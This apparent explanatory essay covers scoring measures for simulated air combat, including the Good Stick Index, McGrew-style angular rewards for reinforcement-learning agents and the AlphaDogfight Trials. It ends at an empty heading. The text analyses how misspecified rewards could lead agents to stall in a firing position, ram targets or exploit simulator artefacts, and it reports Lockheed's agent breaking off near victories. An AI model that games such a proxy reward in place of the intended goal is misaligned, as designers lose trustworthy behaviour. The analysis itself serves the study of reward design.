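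The students probably did not game the scores deliberately, because they did not know what the scores were for. They could plausibly have adjusted to the targets without meaning to, but there is little support for this in the data. If the index had started out good and then gone bad, it should have predicted the tournament better on Monday than on Friday. On Monday, none of the four components had a correlation with placing above about 0.15. By Friday, the two from the tracking runs had dropped to almost nothing and the two from the head-on runs had risen to 0.28. With about 90 students, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.1. These results are at least as consistent with an index that was weak from the beginning as with one that training spoiled.

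In Moore and colleagues' discriminant analysis, the best rule for picking out winners from the two total scores alone gave Friday's score a positive weight and Monday's a negative one. Of two students with equal scores on Friday, it favoured the one who had improved more. This hints that learning the targets did not account for most of the improvement, because otherwise the student who started higher should have been more likely to win. But the effect was tiny, and the rule for the top half of the class gave both days a positive weight.

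All the students may also have become more skilled. A tournament only ranks the students in one class against each other, so if all eight improve equally, their scores rise but their chances of winning stay the same. The narrower spread of scores on Friday would also have made prediction harder. Of the 89 students, 87 said the training had helped them, though this is only their opinion. The researchers could have separated skill from familiarity by flying Friday's runs against new targets, or by matching students at the end of their week against others at the start of theirs, but they did neither.

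The index may have failed partly because the tournament was a noisy measure of skill. A student could be out after two short fights, and a single mistake or a lucky missile could decide either of them. *Issues in Performance Measurement for Military Aviation* (Lane, 1986), a review for the US Navy, explains how such noise limits any prediction. The reliability of a measure is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a perfect measure of skill can correlate with a noisy result no more strongly than the square root of the result's reliability. Lane considers 0.30 a high reliability for measurements in the field. If the tournament's reliability had been 0.30, a perfect index would have had a correlation of only about 0.55 with placing. Nobody measured the tournament's reliability, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the index. Only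 one of the instructors' nine picks was correct, which suggests that the winner was hard to predict by any method.

### What it takes to call a number "skill"

Lane mainly objects that developers of pilot-scoring systems label a number and then treat it as a measure of whatever the label names. Skill in air combat is what psychologists call a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. A measure has construct validity if there is good evidence that it reflects the construct. Lane does not think any single coefficient can establish this. Researchers have to collect many kinds of evidence, for and against, and judge whether it supports the measure overall.

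Lane asks for three properties. The score should represent the events that matter for success, it should rise consistently as skill rises, and differences in the score should come mainly from differences in successful performance. The Good Stick Index arguably has the first property, since pilots regarded all four components as relevant, though Lane considers this kind of evidence necessary but never sufficient. Aiming error lacks the second, if tournament placing reflects skill. The third is doubtful because the score also varied from class to class (F = 4.20). The first class averaged 701 on Friday and the ninth averaged 558, so a student with 630 would have been below average in the first class and well above average in the ninth. The ninth class may have been weaker, but the study does not establish this.

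The index rose with training, as a measure of skill should, but a measure of familiarity with the targets would have risen too, so the rise does not show which of the two the index measured. This is why Lane wants researchers to relate a measure to many outside facts. Moore and colleagues recorded one that deserved more attention, the date each student last flew against an "aggressor" unit, which imitates enemy pilots. Four of the ten students who had done so in the previous 30 days won their tournament, compared with five of the 37 who had never done so. Practice against opponents who fight back may have mattered more than anything in the index. However, the groups are small, and the date of the last such flight had almost no correlation with placing across the whole sample.

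### Measuring how a pilot fights or whether the pilot wins

Lane objects to outcome measures, such as a count of victories in place of the index, because they record only what happened at the end, depend on much besides the pilot, and give an instructor nothing to correct. Portrey, Schreiber and Bennett later made a similar point about kill ratios and missile-hit ratios.

A process measure records what the pilot did along the way. Three parts of the Good Stick Index are process measures, while time to first kill is closer to an outcome measure. Process measures are more stable and more useful for teaching, but they first require evidence of which parts of the process affect the result. Lane's example of how to get that evidence is a series of studies of aircraft carrier landings by Brictson and colleagues. They tracked hundreds of approaches by radar and worked out which positions during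 the descent made a difference. They then reduced their system to a simple score based on which of the ship's arresting wires the aircraft caught. Anyone could have proposed that score at the start, but without a reason to believe it. The designers of the Good Stick Index started with plausible measurements, and the validation came afterwards.

Process measures for air combat are still hard to make. *Normative Performance Measurement in Simulated Air Combat* (2021) describes work on a method for measuring how closely pilots follow prescribed tactics in long-range fights. No general method for this had existed before.

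### A teaching aid or a grade

Moore and colleagues intended instructors to use the index's part scores to see where a student needed help, and the total to rank students. Lane warns that designers of air combat scores tend to mix up these purposes, which need different evidence. An instructor can work on a student's large aiming error even if aiming error does not predict tournament results. Grading students by the total requires evidence that a higher total means a better fighter. The total also hides where a student needs help, because a student who aims well and manoeuvres badly can receive the same total as one who does the opposite.

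The researchers recommended using the index together with the instructor's opinion for grading. They thought it was too early to use the index to select fighter pilots, but that more data might make it a powerful tool for doing so. Lane recounts a later test in which Jenkins (1982) compared pilots with and without simulator training in an advanced weapons course. The two groups did not differ on the Good Stick Index, instructors' ratings or the ratio of kills to losses. Only film records of valid gun and missile shots showed a consistent difference.

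Stoffer (1981), in *Performance Measurement and the Navy's Tactical Aircrew Training System (TACTS)*, reported that users of the Navy's instrumented combat ranges generally opposed a single grade. They feared that training would concentrate on raising it and neglect other skills that a fighter pilot needs. Stoffer called the fear legitimate and proposed instead a composite score that weighted each task by its contribution to success in combat. The Good Stick Index was already a composite, but the Dallas researchers had only 12 winners to work out the weights from.

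## Angular scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Burgin and Sidor devised their 1988 performance index to judge fights. Divided by 100, the same formula now forms part of a reward for learning agents, which researchers call the McGrew score. The score multiplies an angular part, *A*, by a range part:

$$A = \frac{(1-ATA/180^\circ)+(1-AA/180^\circ)}{2}, \qquad S = A\,e^{-|R-R_d|/L}.$$

Here *R* is the range, *R*<sub>d</sub> is the range the designer wants, and *L* sets how quickly the score falls as the aircraft moves away from that range. An aircraft scores 1 when it is directly behind its opponent at the desired range with its nose on the target. It scores 0 when the positions are reversed.

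### From a scoring formula to a reward

*Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (Kurniawan, Vamplew and colleagues, 2020) credits the score to McGrew, How and colleagues (2010), who trained a simulated aircraft to fight one opponent in level flight at a fixed speed. They used approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the future reward from each position and picks the manoeuvre with the best prospects. They attributed the method's success partly to reward shaping, and also used the result to fly very small aircraft indoors at MIT. The learner had a slight performance advantage over its opponent, and McGrew had earlier reported that the method could learn to exploit an opponent's way of manoeuvring. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform against an equal or unfamiliar opponent.

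Kurniawan and colleagues wanted an agent to learn to pursue a manoeuvring aircraft, a narrower aim than winning fights. They used a two-dimensional simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Every episode lasted 700 steps, and the reward had no term for a kill. For that task, the McGrew score is close to the true objective. The agents trained against a target flying straight, then chased targets along four new paths. The researchers' own method averaged 0.92 on the first path and 0.40 on the fourth, apparently also measured by the McGrew score. The experiment tested whether the pursuit skill carries over to new targets, but not whether a good pursuer wins fights.

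A year earlier, *Research on Autonomous Maneuvering Decision of UCAV based on Approximate Dynamic Programming* used almost the same formula in three-dimensional combat, weighting it equally with speed advantage and height advantage. Kurniawan and colleagues work in degrees and set *L* to 5 × 180, or 900 metres. The 2019 version has π in place of 180, so copying the setting of 5 into it would make *L* about 16 metres. An aircraft 100 metres from the desired range would then keep 0.2% of its angular score instead of 89%. The 2019 formula also lacks the absolute value, which may be a misprint. As printed, its range part keeps growing as the aircraft closes past the desired range, which would give an agent trained on it an incentive to fly into its target.

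### Different dangers, same score

Like the 1988 index, the angular part depends only on the sum of the two angles, so it is 0.5 both in a head-on pass with guns bearing (0° and 180°) and when the aircraft fly side by side (90° and 90°). Kurniawan and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the score to speed up learning, so at the desired range the reward is zero in both positions.

Meeting head-on is much more dangerous than flying side by side. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which an aircraft inside its opponent's weapon engagement zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each step. If two aircraft meet head-on inside that zone and both fire, there is a 64% chance that neither survives the first step. Two aircraft flying side by side cannot hit each other. In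 an earlier study with a different simulator, Selmonaj and colleagues found that most of their agents' remaining losses came when an agent and its opponent faced each other and fired at the same time. Those agents were rewarded for kills, not for angles at every step, so a McGrew score did not cause the losses. But the losses do show that the head-on position, which the McGrew score overrates, is dangerous in practice.

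A learning agent also takes later rewards into account, so it can learn to avoid head-on passes if it is penalized for losing the aircraft. Kurniawan and colleagues' agents received no such penalty, and nothing else in their reward accounted for the danger of these passes.

A second problem with multiplying by the range part is that a defender's score can fall as it escapes. Suppose an aircraft's ATA and AA are both 150°, so its opponent is behind it and pointing within 30° of it. With Kurniawan and colleagues' settings, the defender scores 0.17 at the desired range of 380 metres and 0.03 after escaping to two kilometres. This hardly matters in a pursuit exercise, but it would discourage an agent that has to survive from escaping.

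### What the agents earn and what counts as success

Tasbas, Sahin and Ure (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat*, use thresholds instead of a smooth score. At each step an agent earns

$$r = 1-\frac{ATA}{30^\circ}$$

if it is between 10 and 100 metres from its opponent, with an ATA of at most 30° and an AA below 60°. It loses the corresponding amount when the opponent has that position, and a collision costs 1. Everything else earns zero, including both the head-on and the side-by-side position. The distances are short because the simulated aircraft fly at only 4 to 8 metres per second.

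The reward has no term for a kill. In tests, the first agent to reach the striking angle within striking distance wins, a rule the researchers based on the reward. They tested four versions of an agent trained by self-play, each in 1,000 fights against an agent trained without it. Three versions won between 726 and 758 fights. The fourth, whose training opponent moved at random 90% of the time, won 574. These results are good evidence that self-play helps an agent reach the rewarded position first, but the tests don't measure whether that position is worth reaching.

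Training also differed from testing in that it rewarded the agent for staying in the desired position, while the tests counted only whether it got there. The best training score was 107 in episodes of 200 steps. An agent can earn at most 1 per step, so it must have spent more than half the episode in that position.

*TempFuser* describes a more elaborate reward for a simulated F-16. The agent earns up to 5 points per step for keeping its opponent in its damage zone and loses 5 for being in the opponent's. A pursuit term with a weight of 2 depends on range, ATA and the aircraft's energy. Other terms discourage low flying and encourage a suitable energy and a safe angle of attack. In a head-on pass, the two damage-zone terms cancel, but the agent can still earn points for pointing at its opponent because the pursuit term ignores the AA. The researchers judged the agent by wins, losses, damage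 inflicted and its own remaining life. The damage-zone reward is closely tied to damage, but a win also requires the agent to finish the fight.

The two 2025 studies by Selmonaj and colleagues divide the work among several policies, which are learned rules for choosing actions. A "commander" policy decides which of the others should fly. In the earlier study, the fighting policy earns between 1 and 2 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind. The reward was also meant to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula adds the fraction of ammunition used, so an agent trained on it would earn more for a kill after wasting some shots. This may be an error in the paper and not in the program.

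In the later study, an "engage" policy earns up to 0.05 per step for good posture (a favourable combination of angles and range) and nothing for a kill. An "attack" policy earns 1 to 10 points for a kill, depending on how squarely behind the opponent it was, plus up to 0.01 per step for a looser version of posture. The paper calls the angle in the kill reward the ATA, but its description fits the angle from the opponent's tail, which is the AA in the convention used here. The looser posture reward leaves out this angle, so the attack policy can earn it in a head-on approach. The commander's reward depends only on kills and losses. A team wins only by destroying every opponent, so its win rate is a useful check on the posture rewards.

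*ACE*, Greco's 2026 master's thesis, uses the ATA and AA as evaluation measures and, in some experiments, as inputs to the agent. Giving an agent its angles as inputs gives it no reason to favour any particular value, but the basic reward also depends on nose alignment and position, so the angles are not held-out measures. The number of shots landed is a better check. In ten test fights between two agents that had trained against each other, one averaged 15.0 hits and a reward of 0.08, and the other averaged 1.7 hits and a reward of −0.85. This check is only partly independent because the reward included a bonus for hits, and it shows which agent was better without showing how good either was.

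| Study | Main rewards in training | Reported success | Is the check independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurniawan and colleagues | McGrew score minus 0.5 | Apparently McGrew score on new paths | No, only the paths are new |
| Tasbas and colleagues | Time spent tracking from behind | Reaching a striking position first | No |
| *TempFuser* | Pursuit, damage zone, energy and safety | Wins, losses, damage and life | Partly |
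| Selmonaj and colleagues, earlier study, fighting policy | Kills and losses | Wins, losses and draws | Little, but the reward is close to the goal |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, later study | Posture, kills and losses, depending on the policy | Wins, losses and draws | Yes for posture, little for kills |
| Greco | Alignment, range, engagement zone, hits and safety | Angles and shots landed | No for angles, partly for shots |

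A held-out measure is most useful when the reward is a proxy for the outcome designers want. If the reward is that outcome, using it for both training and testing does little harm.

### When holding position pays more than shooting

Suppose an agent behind its opponent earns 0.9 per step for tracking it, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it can hold the position forever, the stream of rewards is worth

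$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\times0.9=\frac{0.9}{1-0.99}=90.$$

A kill ends the fight and the stream. An immediate kill worth 50 is therefore a bad bargain for the agent, while one worth 1,000 is a good one. More generally, if the agent tracks for *n* steps and then scores a kill worth *K*, its total is

$$90+0.99^n(K-90).$$

When *K* is below 90, the total rises with every step of delay. With a kill worth 50, waiting 100 steps before shooting raises the total from 50 to about 75, and never shooting raises it to 90. When *K* is above 90, any delay lowers the total. An agent that can hold its position and shoot successfully at any time should therefore never shoot in the first case and shoot immediately in the second.

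The break-even value depends heavily on the discount factor. With the same tracking reward, it is 18 at a discount factor of 0.95, which Selmonaj and colleagues used in their earlier study, and 180 at 0.995, which they used in the later one. It also scales with the weight on tracking. If the kill is worth 50, reducing that weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers the value of endless tracking from 90 to 45, so the agent should shoot.

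A time limit changes the best strategy from never shooting to shooting at the last moment, provided the agent can observe how much time remains. Delaying a kill with a reward of 50 by one step loses 0.5 through discounting but gains 0.9 from tracking, so the agent should wait until the final step. If it won't get another chance to shoot, it should shoot once 80 or fewer steps remain, because tracking for the remaining steps would earn less than 50.

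If the opponent has a 1% chance of escaping at each step, and the agent earns no reward after an escape, endless tracking is worth only about 45, so the kill worth 50 becomes the better choice. A reward that encourages stalling against a passive target may therefore work well against a capable one.

Subtracting a constant from the reward, as Kurniawan and colleagues do, can also remove the incentive to stall. If the constant is 0.5, an agent that earned 0.9 per step now earns 0.4, so endless tracking is worth 40, less than the 50 for a kill. But an agent in a poor position, with a score of 0.1, now loses 0.4 per step. If it expects to stay there indefinitely, its total is −40, and it would do better to crash deliberately for a penalty of 5. Neither effect arises in Kurniawan and colleagues' experiment, where every episode has the same length. Greco's small penalty for each step has the same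 two effects in fights that can end early.

Published rewards fall on both sides of the break-even point. In Selmonaj and colleagues' later study, the attack policy can earn at most 2 points from endless posture, while a kill from directly behind earns 10. Under the reward formula, a kill earns more than 2 points whenever the attacker is within about 141° of the opponent's tail, so waiting forever could beat an immediate kill only in nearly head-on attacks. The engage policy can earn up to 10 points from endless posture and nothing from a kill, and it loses 0.5 for every shot. On its own it should stall, which suits its job of gaining a position from which the commander can switch to the attack policy.

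*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and −1,000 for defeat in long-range missile fights, plus a reward at each step for ATA and distance. The large reward for victory and penalty for defeat make stalling less attractive, but whether they are large enough depends on the discount factor and the weights on the reward terms.

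### What the agents did

None of these studies documents an agent that holds a firing position but does not shoot. Some could not have detected this behavior because neither their rewards nor their tests include kills. Greco warns that badly designed rewards can lead to "safe orbiting or indecisive chasing", but describes this as a general risk rather than a measured result.

The *TempFuser* results are the best evidence against stalling. The trained agent won between 86% and 94% of its fights against five types of aircraft, and at least 99.5% of the fights against each type ended in a win or a loss. This happened even though the agent got no separate reward for a kill and could in principle have trailed just outside the damage zone, collecting the pursuit reward for up to 9,000 steps.

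Undecided fights would not have proved stalling anyway, because they can have other causes. A simpler neural network left 67% of its fights against the Su-27 undecided, but it inflicted very little damage and probably could not get into a firing position. The simulator's scripted pilot, which has no reward to exploit, left about 35% undecided against the same aircraft. Time limits can also leave fights undecided. Selmonaj and colleagues made their later tests ten times longer than training because larger battles otherwise ended mostly in draws.

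*TempFuser* also shows, through selected examples, that an agent trained partly on angles can give up a good angle for a better position later. Against a faster Su-30, the agent got its nose to within 1.4° of the opponent but could not keep the Su-30 in its damage zone. It then dived and cut across the turn, a manoeuvre called a low yo-yo, letting the pointing error grow before bringing the opponent into the zone. In another fight, it followed an F/A-18 at slightly above the speed of sound without overshooting.

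*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) appears to guard against the opposite failure. One of its rewards rises steadily as the distance to the opponent shrinks, which would encourage an agent to keep closing until it collides. The reward for success applies only if a missile hits, and explicitly excludes ramming. It is unclear whether an agent had actually tried ramming.

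Selmonaj and colleagues did see a positional reward fail in their earlier study. Their escape policy originally received only penalties, including −2 for losing the aircraft and −5 for leaving the permitted area. They tried adding 0.1 per step when the agent was more than 13 kilometres from its opponents and subtracting 0.1 when it was within 6 kilometres. A second version also accounted for speed. During training, agents with either version survived slightly less long than those that received only penalties. In tests, they were defeated more often, especially those trained with the speed version, which flew out of the area more often.

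The researchers attribute the failure to the agent being able to collect enough positive reward to keep its total above zero even after it was shot down. At 0.1 per step, 21 steps are enough to outweigh the penalty of 2. But a positive total doesn't by itself give the agent an incentive to be shot down, since staying alive at a distance would earn even more. Discounting may explain more of the failure. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 5 that is 50 steps away counts for only about 0.38, or roughly four steps of the distance bonus. An agent could therefore accept a later exit from the area in return for a few good steps now. As printed, the speed bonus also required more than 600 knots, the top speed of one of the two aircraft types, so that type could never earn it.

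In the same study, an imperfect angular reward apparently did more good than harm. The commander earned a bonus of 0.1 for ordering an attack when the agent was within 5 kilometres of an opponent and had an ATA below 15°, even if the opponent was pointing straight back at it. It earned the same bonus for ordering an escape in certain bad positions. The researchers trained eight versions of the commander with these bonuses and eight without. The win rate was higher with the bonuses in six of the eight comparisons, and the best version rose from 55.9% to 63.7%. In the other two, the win rate fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, which is well within chance for tests of 1,000 fights.

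### Paying for progress instead of position

Removing positional rewards altogether would prevent stalling, but then an untrained agent might never earn anything, which is why one team in the AlphaDogfight Trials added them, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to give frequent guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number called a potential, Φ, to every state of the fight. The McGrew score could serve as one. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

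$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Moving to a better position earns points, and moving back gives them up. Over *T* steps, the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. An agent that circles back to its starting state earns nothing when γ is 1, and loses a little when γ is smaller and the potential is positive.

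If the agent in the earlier example starts with a potential of 0.9 and the kill is worth 50, endless tracking now earns −0.009 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9. An immediate kill earns 50 − 0.9 = 49.1, if the potential is zero once the fight ends. The kill is better by exactly 50, the same margin as without shaping. Changing the potential changes both totals equally, so using a McGrew score as the potential cannot make stalling the best choice, despite the score's blind spot.

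The guarantee holds only if the discount factor in *F* matches the one used in training and the potential depends only on the state. In fights that end, the potential of every final state must also be zero, or at least the same for all endings reached at the same time. Otherwise the leftover term γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) rewards some endings more than others. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of extra reward based on a state, an action and the next state has this guarantee in every environment, though another kind may still work in a particular one.

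Small departures from the formula can bring the problem back. In Greco's simplest exercise, an agent must fly to a fixed target. It earns one point for each unit of distance it gains but loses only half a point for each unit it gives up. Flying ten units closer and then ten units away earns a net five points, and the agent can repeat this. A 50-point bonus for reaching the target works against this incentive. Greco intended the penalty to encourage steady approaches, but it would have had to be a full point per unit to make the loop worthless.

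The defensive policy in Selmonaj and colleagues' later study comes closer. It receives a reward equal to the change in its distance from the enemy, divided by the size of the map, but the formula omits the discount factor of 0.995. This is equivalent to adding a reward of 0.005Φ(*s′*) at every step, so the agent is still rewarded for staying far away. If the potential never exceeds 1, these added rewards can total at most 1, compared with a penalty of 5 for being shot down or crashing. The omission is probably harmless, and a defender is supposed to keep its distance anyway.

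Even when a designer meets every condition, the guarantee covers only the best possible policy. If training stops early, the agent may keep bad behavior that the potential encouraged, and a misleading potential can slow learning. The method also preserves any fault in the original reward, so if that reward counts ramming as a kill, the agent still has an incentive to ram. In self-play, the guarantee applies to the best response to a given opponent, but shaping can still affect which opponents emerge during training.

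*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* describes a method that starts training on an easier task with hand-designed rewards and gradually shifts to the original task, where rewards are rare. Agents trained this way won an average of 67.4% of their fights against agents trained with only one kind of reward. The average combines results against both kinds of opponent, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from starting with the hand-designed rewards and how much from later removing them.

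## The AlphaDogfight Trials: winning by the simulator's rules

In 2019 and 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest among eight teams whose programs flew simulated F-16s. Most of the learning agents described so far fought under rules their own designers had picked. In the Trials, programs with different rewards competed under one scoring rule, so a team could lose because its reward differed from that rule.

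DARPA held the contest to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme to automate dogfighting and build pilots' trust in AI. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the entrants ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, and they had less than a year to develop their programs.

### What counted as a hit

The organisers, DeMay and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gave every program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation at each moment. They call this unrealistic.

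The simulator did not model bullets. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Lockheed Martin's account of its own entry, gives the rule that replaced them. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside its weapon engagement zone, which had the same limits as in *TempFuser*: 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of where the nose pointed. At a range of *d* feet, the damage per second was

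$$D = \frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

so it fell from 1 at the near edge of the zone to 0 at the far edge. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet. If neither had happened after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The paper lists no rule for collisions.

This formula makes a head-on pass very valuable. Suppose full health is 1 and two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of *v* feet per second. An aircraft that keeps its nose on the target all the way through the zone inflicts

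$$\int_{500}^{3000}\frac{3000-d}{2500}\cdot\frac{dd}{v}=\frac{1250}{v}.$$

If each aircraft flies at 400 knots, *v* is about 1,350 feet per second, and the pass inflicts 0.93 damage in under two seconds, nearly enough to destroy an F-16. Both aircraft are at the same range throughout, so two perfect shots would do equal damage. The aircraft that keeps its nose within that one degree for longer, especially at close range, wins.

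### Heron's forward gun attacks

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the contest with a program that did this extremely well. The program turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision (Center for Public Integrity, *Round One*, 2020). In the final it beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4. Ben Bell, a machine learning engineer at Heron, said that both programs were often pointed straight at each other and doing damage, and that Heron won many of the fights when Lockheed's nose was off by one degree (Sandboxx News, *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*).

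Heron's program then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed extra information meant to match what the program received. The program won 5 to 0, mostly with quick kills at the merge, the point where the two aircraft pass each other. In the last fight, Banger survived the early merges by making hard turns out of the program's plane of motion, but still lost. By one count, the program made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none.

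Lockheed Martin's program also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5 to 0, shooting from head-on and from the side, so the human's defeat didn't depend on a quirk that only Heron had found.

### Whether the tactic exploited the simulator

Several people close to the contest doubted that the win would carry over to real fights. In training, American pilots may not normally pass within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The Center for Public Integrity points out that the distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The rules in Lockheed Martin's paper did not penalize near misses. Banger said afterwards that the program was free of the limits ingrained in Air Force pilots, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* adds that the program exploited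 the habits those limits produce.

The analyst Edward Hunt objected in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that the program had perfect knowledge of its opponent and focused only on the next five to ten seconds, which would be "almost a sure way to lose" against several aircraft with missiles and other sensors. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, acknowledged in The Next Web that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it the advantage.

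Artefacts of that kind were possible, though nobody has shown that Heron's accuracy came from one. Lockheed Martin's engineers found that the same network gave outputs differing by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The difference compounded fifty times a second and was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. They dealt with this by truncating the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

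Commander Price, a Navy officer, made the best case for the tactic in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*. He explains that pilots don't practise head-on gunshots because the risk of a mid-air collision is too high. In a real fight, the goal at the merge is to kill the enemy before the enemy can shoot. A head-on gunshot is seldom worth the risk for a human, who has about three seconds to aim while avoiding a crash, but the program could refine its aim fast enough to take the shot. Price was impressed, but he called the perfect information and the missing rules of engagement "not inconsequential details".

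Bell said that Heron's agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and minimising its own risk, so it would take a 51% chance of a kill at a neutral merge. He also said that Heron could make the agent more cautious, and that a tactic that frightens human pilots can still work.

The appeal to training rules seems to me the weakest of the objections, because a wartime enemy doesn't have to obey them. They do make the 5 to 0 score less informative, since Banger began by fighting the way those rules had taught. Bell's 51% raises a harder problem, which concerns what the designers want. Suppose every attack destroys exactly one of the two aircraft, a kill is worth 1, losing one's own aircraft costs *w*, and turning away is worth nothing. Attacking with a probability *p* of winning pays only if

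$$p>\frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With *w* = 1 the threshold is 50%, which fits Bell's description. An air force that weighs a lost aircraft three times as heavily as a kill (*w* = 3) should require 75%. In twenty attacks at 51%, it would lose about ten aircraft.

Heron's record was much better than 51%. Against other programs it had 213 kills and 16 losses. Kills were 93% of the total, which would justify attacking even if a loss counted ten times as much as a kill. But those 16 losses reflect only the dangers that the simulator took into account. Collisions, debris and a second enemy could change the figure, and the contest results don't show by how much.

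The teams had to win simulated gunfights, and Heron won them, so I don't think the Trials were a proxy failure in the ordinary sense. DARPA's stated goal was to earn pilots' respect by showing that a program could learn basic dogfighting. Javorsek said the Trials had accomplished "exactly what we'd set out to do", though he also called the environment limited. The contest score becomes a proxy when someone uses it to predict real combat, and the Trials had no held-out measure to test that prediction. The match against Banger introduced a new opponent but kept the same simulator and damage formula. If the prediction fails, it will probably be an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the program won in situations that trained pilots mostly avoid.

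### Lockheed Martin's controller

Lockheed Martin's entry shows a gap between reward and score more clearly, because the company published its formulas. Its engineers trained three policies to fly the aircraft, each with its own reward, and then a fourth, the policy selector, to choose among them ten times a second. Each of the three issued controls fifty times a second and could fight a whole battle alone.

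| Policy | Positional reward | Reward for its own shots | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Being behind the opponent with the nose on it | Up to 3 | Works its way onto the tail |
| Aggressive shooter | Small ATA only | Up to about 3.7, highest near 1,200 feet | Takes the most damaging shots from any side |
| Conservative shooter | Small ATA only | Up to 3, roughly constant with range | Keeps a scoring position and avoids fire at all ranges |
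| Policy selector | Small ATA, with a relatively small weight | Up to 5 | Chooses one of the other three |

Pilots use the term "control zone" for a region behind an aircraft from which its pilot cannot shake off a pursuer. The positional reward for that policy is close to 1 directly behind the opponent with the nose on target, and close to −1 anywhere well ahead of the opponent's wings. A head-on pass therefore scores about as badly as being chased, whereas the McGrew score puts it halfway between chasing and being chased. The policy also earned a reward for closing in from behind, with a penalty for getting too close, to discourage overshooting.

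The shooters' positional reward does not depend on the AA, so they learned to attack from every side. The reward is −(ATA/180°)^(4/9), and the exponent strengthens the incentive to aim finely. Reducing the ATA from 10° to 1° improves the reward by about 0.18 per step, compared with 0.05 if the penalty were proportional to the angle.

All four policies lost points for letting the opponent aim at them and for flying low, with the altitude penalty starting a few hundred feet above the 1,000-foot limit. (The printed formula for the aiming penalty has two minus signs that cancel, which would make it a reward, but the paper's description makes clear that it was a penalty.) A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the low-level policies, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. Training took up to a month for a low-level policy and up to a week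 for the selector.

The engineers wanted the selector's reward to follow the contest's score, so they made the terms for giving and taking fire dominate it. They also tried a version with only those two terms, which removed the ATA and altitude penalties. Each version fought 300 test fights, 100 against each of three opponents that the company had built itself:

| Selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws |
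|---|---|---|---|
| Shots, ATA and altitude (the version entered) | 191 | 57 | 52 |
| Shots only | 150 | 59 | 91 |

Losses hardly changed, but nearly forty more fights ended without a result. In this case a positional reward helped the agent finish fights, although such rewards can in principle encourage stalling. The comparison used only one trained selector of each kind, and their control-zone policies had trained for different lengths of time, so it is suggestive at most.

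### How it gave away near victories

Lockheed Martin's program scored 7% more shots than Heron but lost 16 of their 20 fights. Its shots came from farther away and did less damage. It seldom survived the first head-on exchange, though Heron often finished these fights with little health left. When Lockheed's program did survive, it could generally get and keep the better position. By the older standard of which plane ends up behind the other, it may well have been the better dogfighter.

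The engineers noticed that their program seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept shooting. They suspected the cause was their decision to give the aircraft ten times the normal health in training. They had done this because fights tended to end soon after the first shot, which left few examples of shooting to learn from. Training in such long fights can teach a program to put a better position later ahead of damage now. The engineers had also left the opponent's health out of the program's observations and its reward. They wrote that they had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

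The printed formulas suggest a further cause. In all four policies, the reward for a shot fades out as the range drops below about 1,000 feet. At 800 feet the simulator inflicts damage at 88% of its maximum rate, but the agent's reward for that shot is only about 2% of its full value. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights hardly fades until about 500 feet. It also applies out to roughly 4,100 feet and to an opponent aiming up to two degrees off, well outside the zone where the simulator inflicts damage. A program trained this way should tend to leave a close head-on exchange, because it can still lose points there but can gain almost none.

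Under the contest's rules, breaking off at 800 feet gave up the damage available between 800 and 500 feet, which is about 23% of the total for a pass if the two aircraft close at constant speed. Nobody has retrained the program with a corrected range factor, so how much each cause contributed is unknown. The reward doesn't look careless, because breaking off at 800 feet would be sensible in a real aircraft. The engineers argued that their program might make a more trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most. It may have lost the final partly because its reward was closer than the contest's score to what a pilot would want.

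### The organisers' own agent

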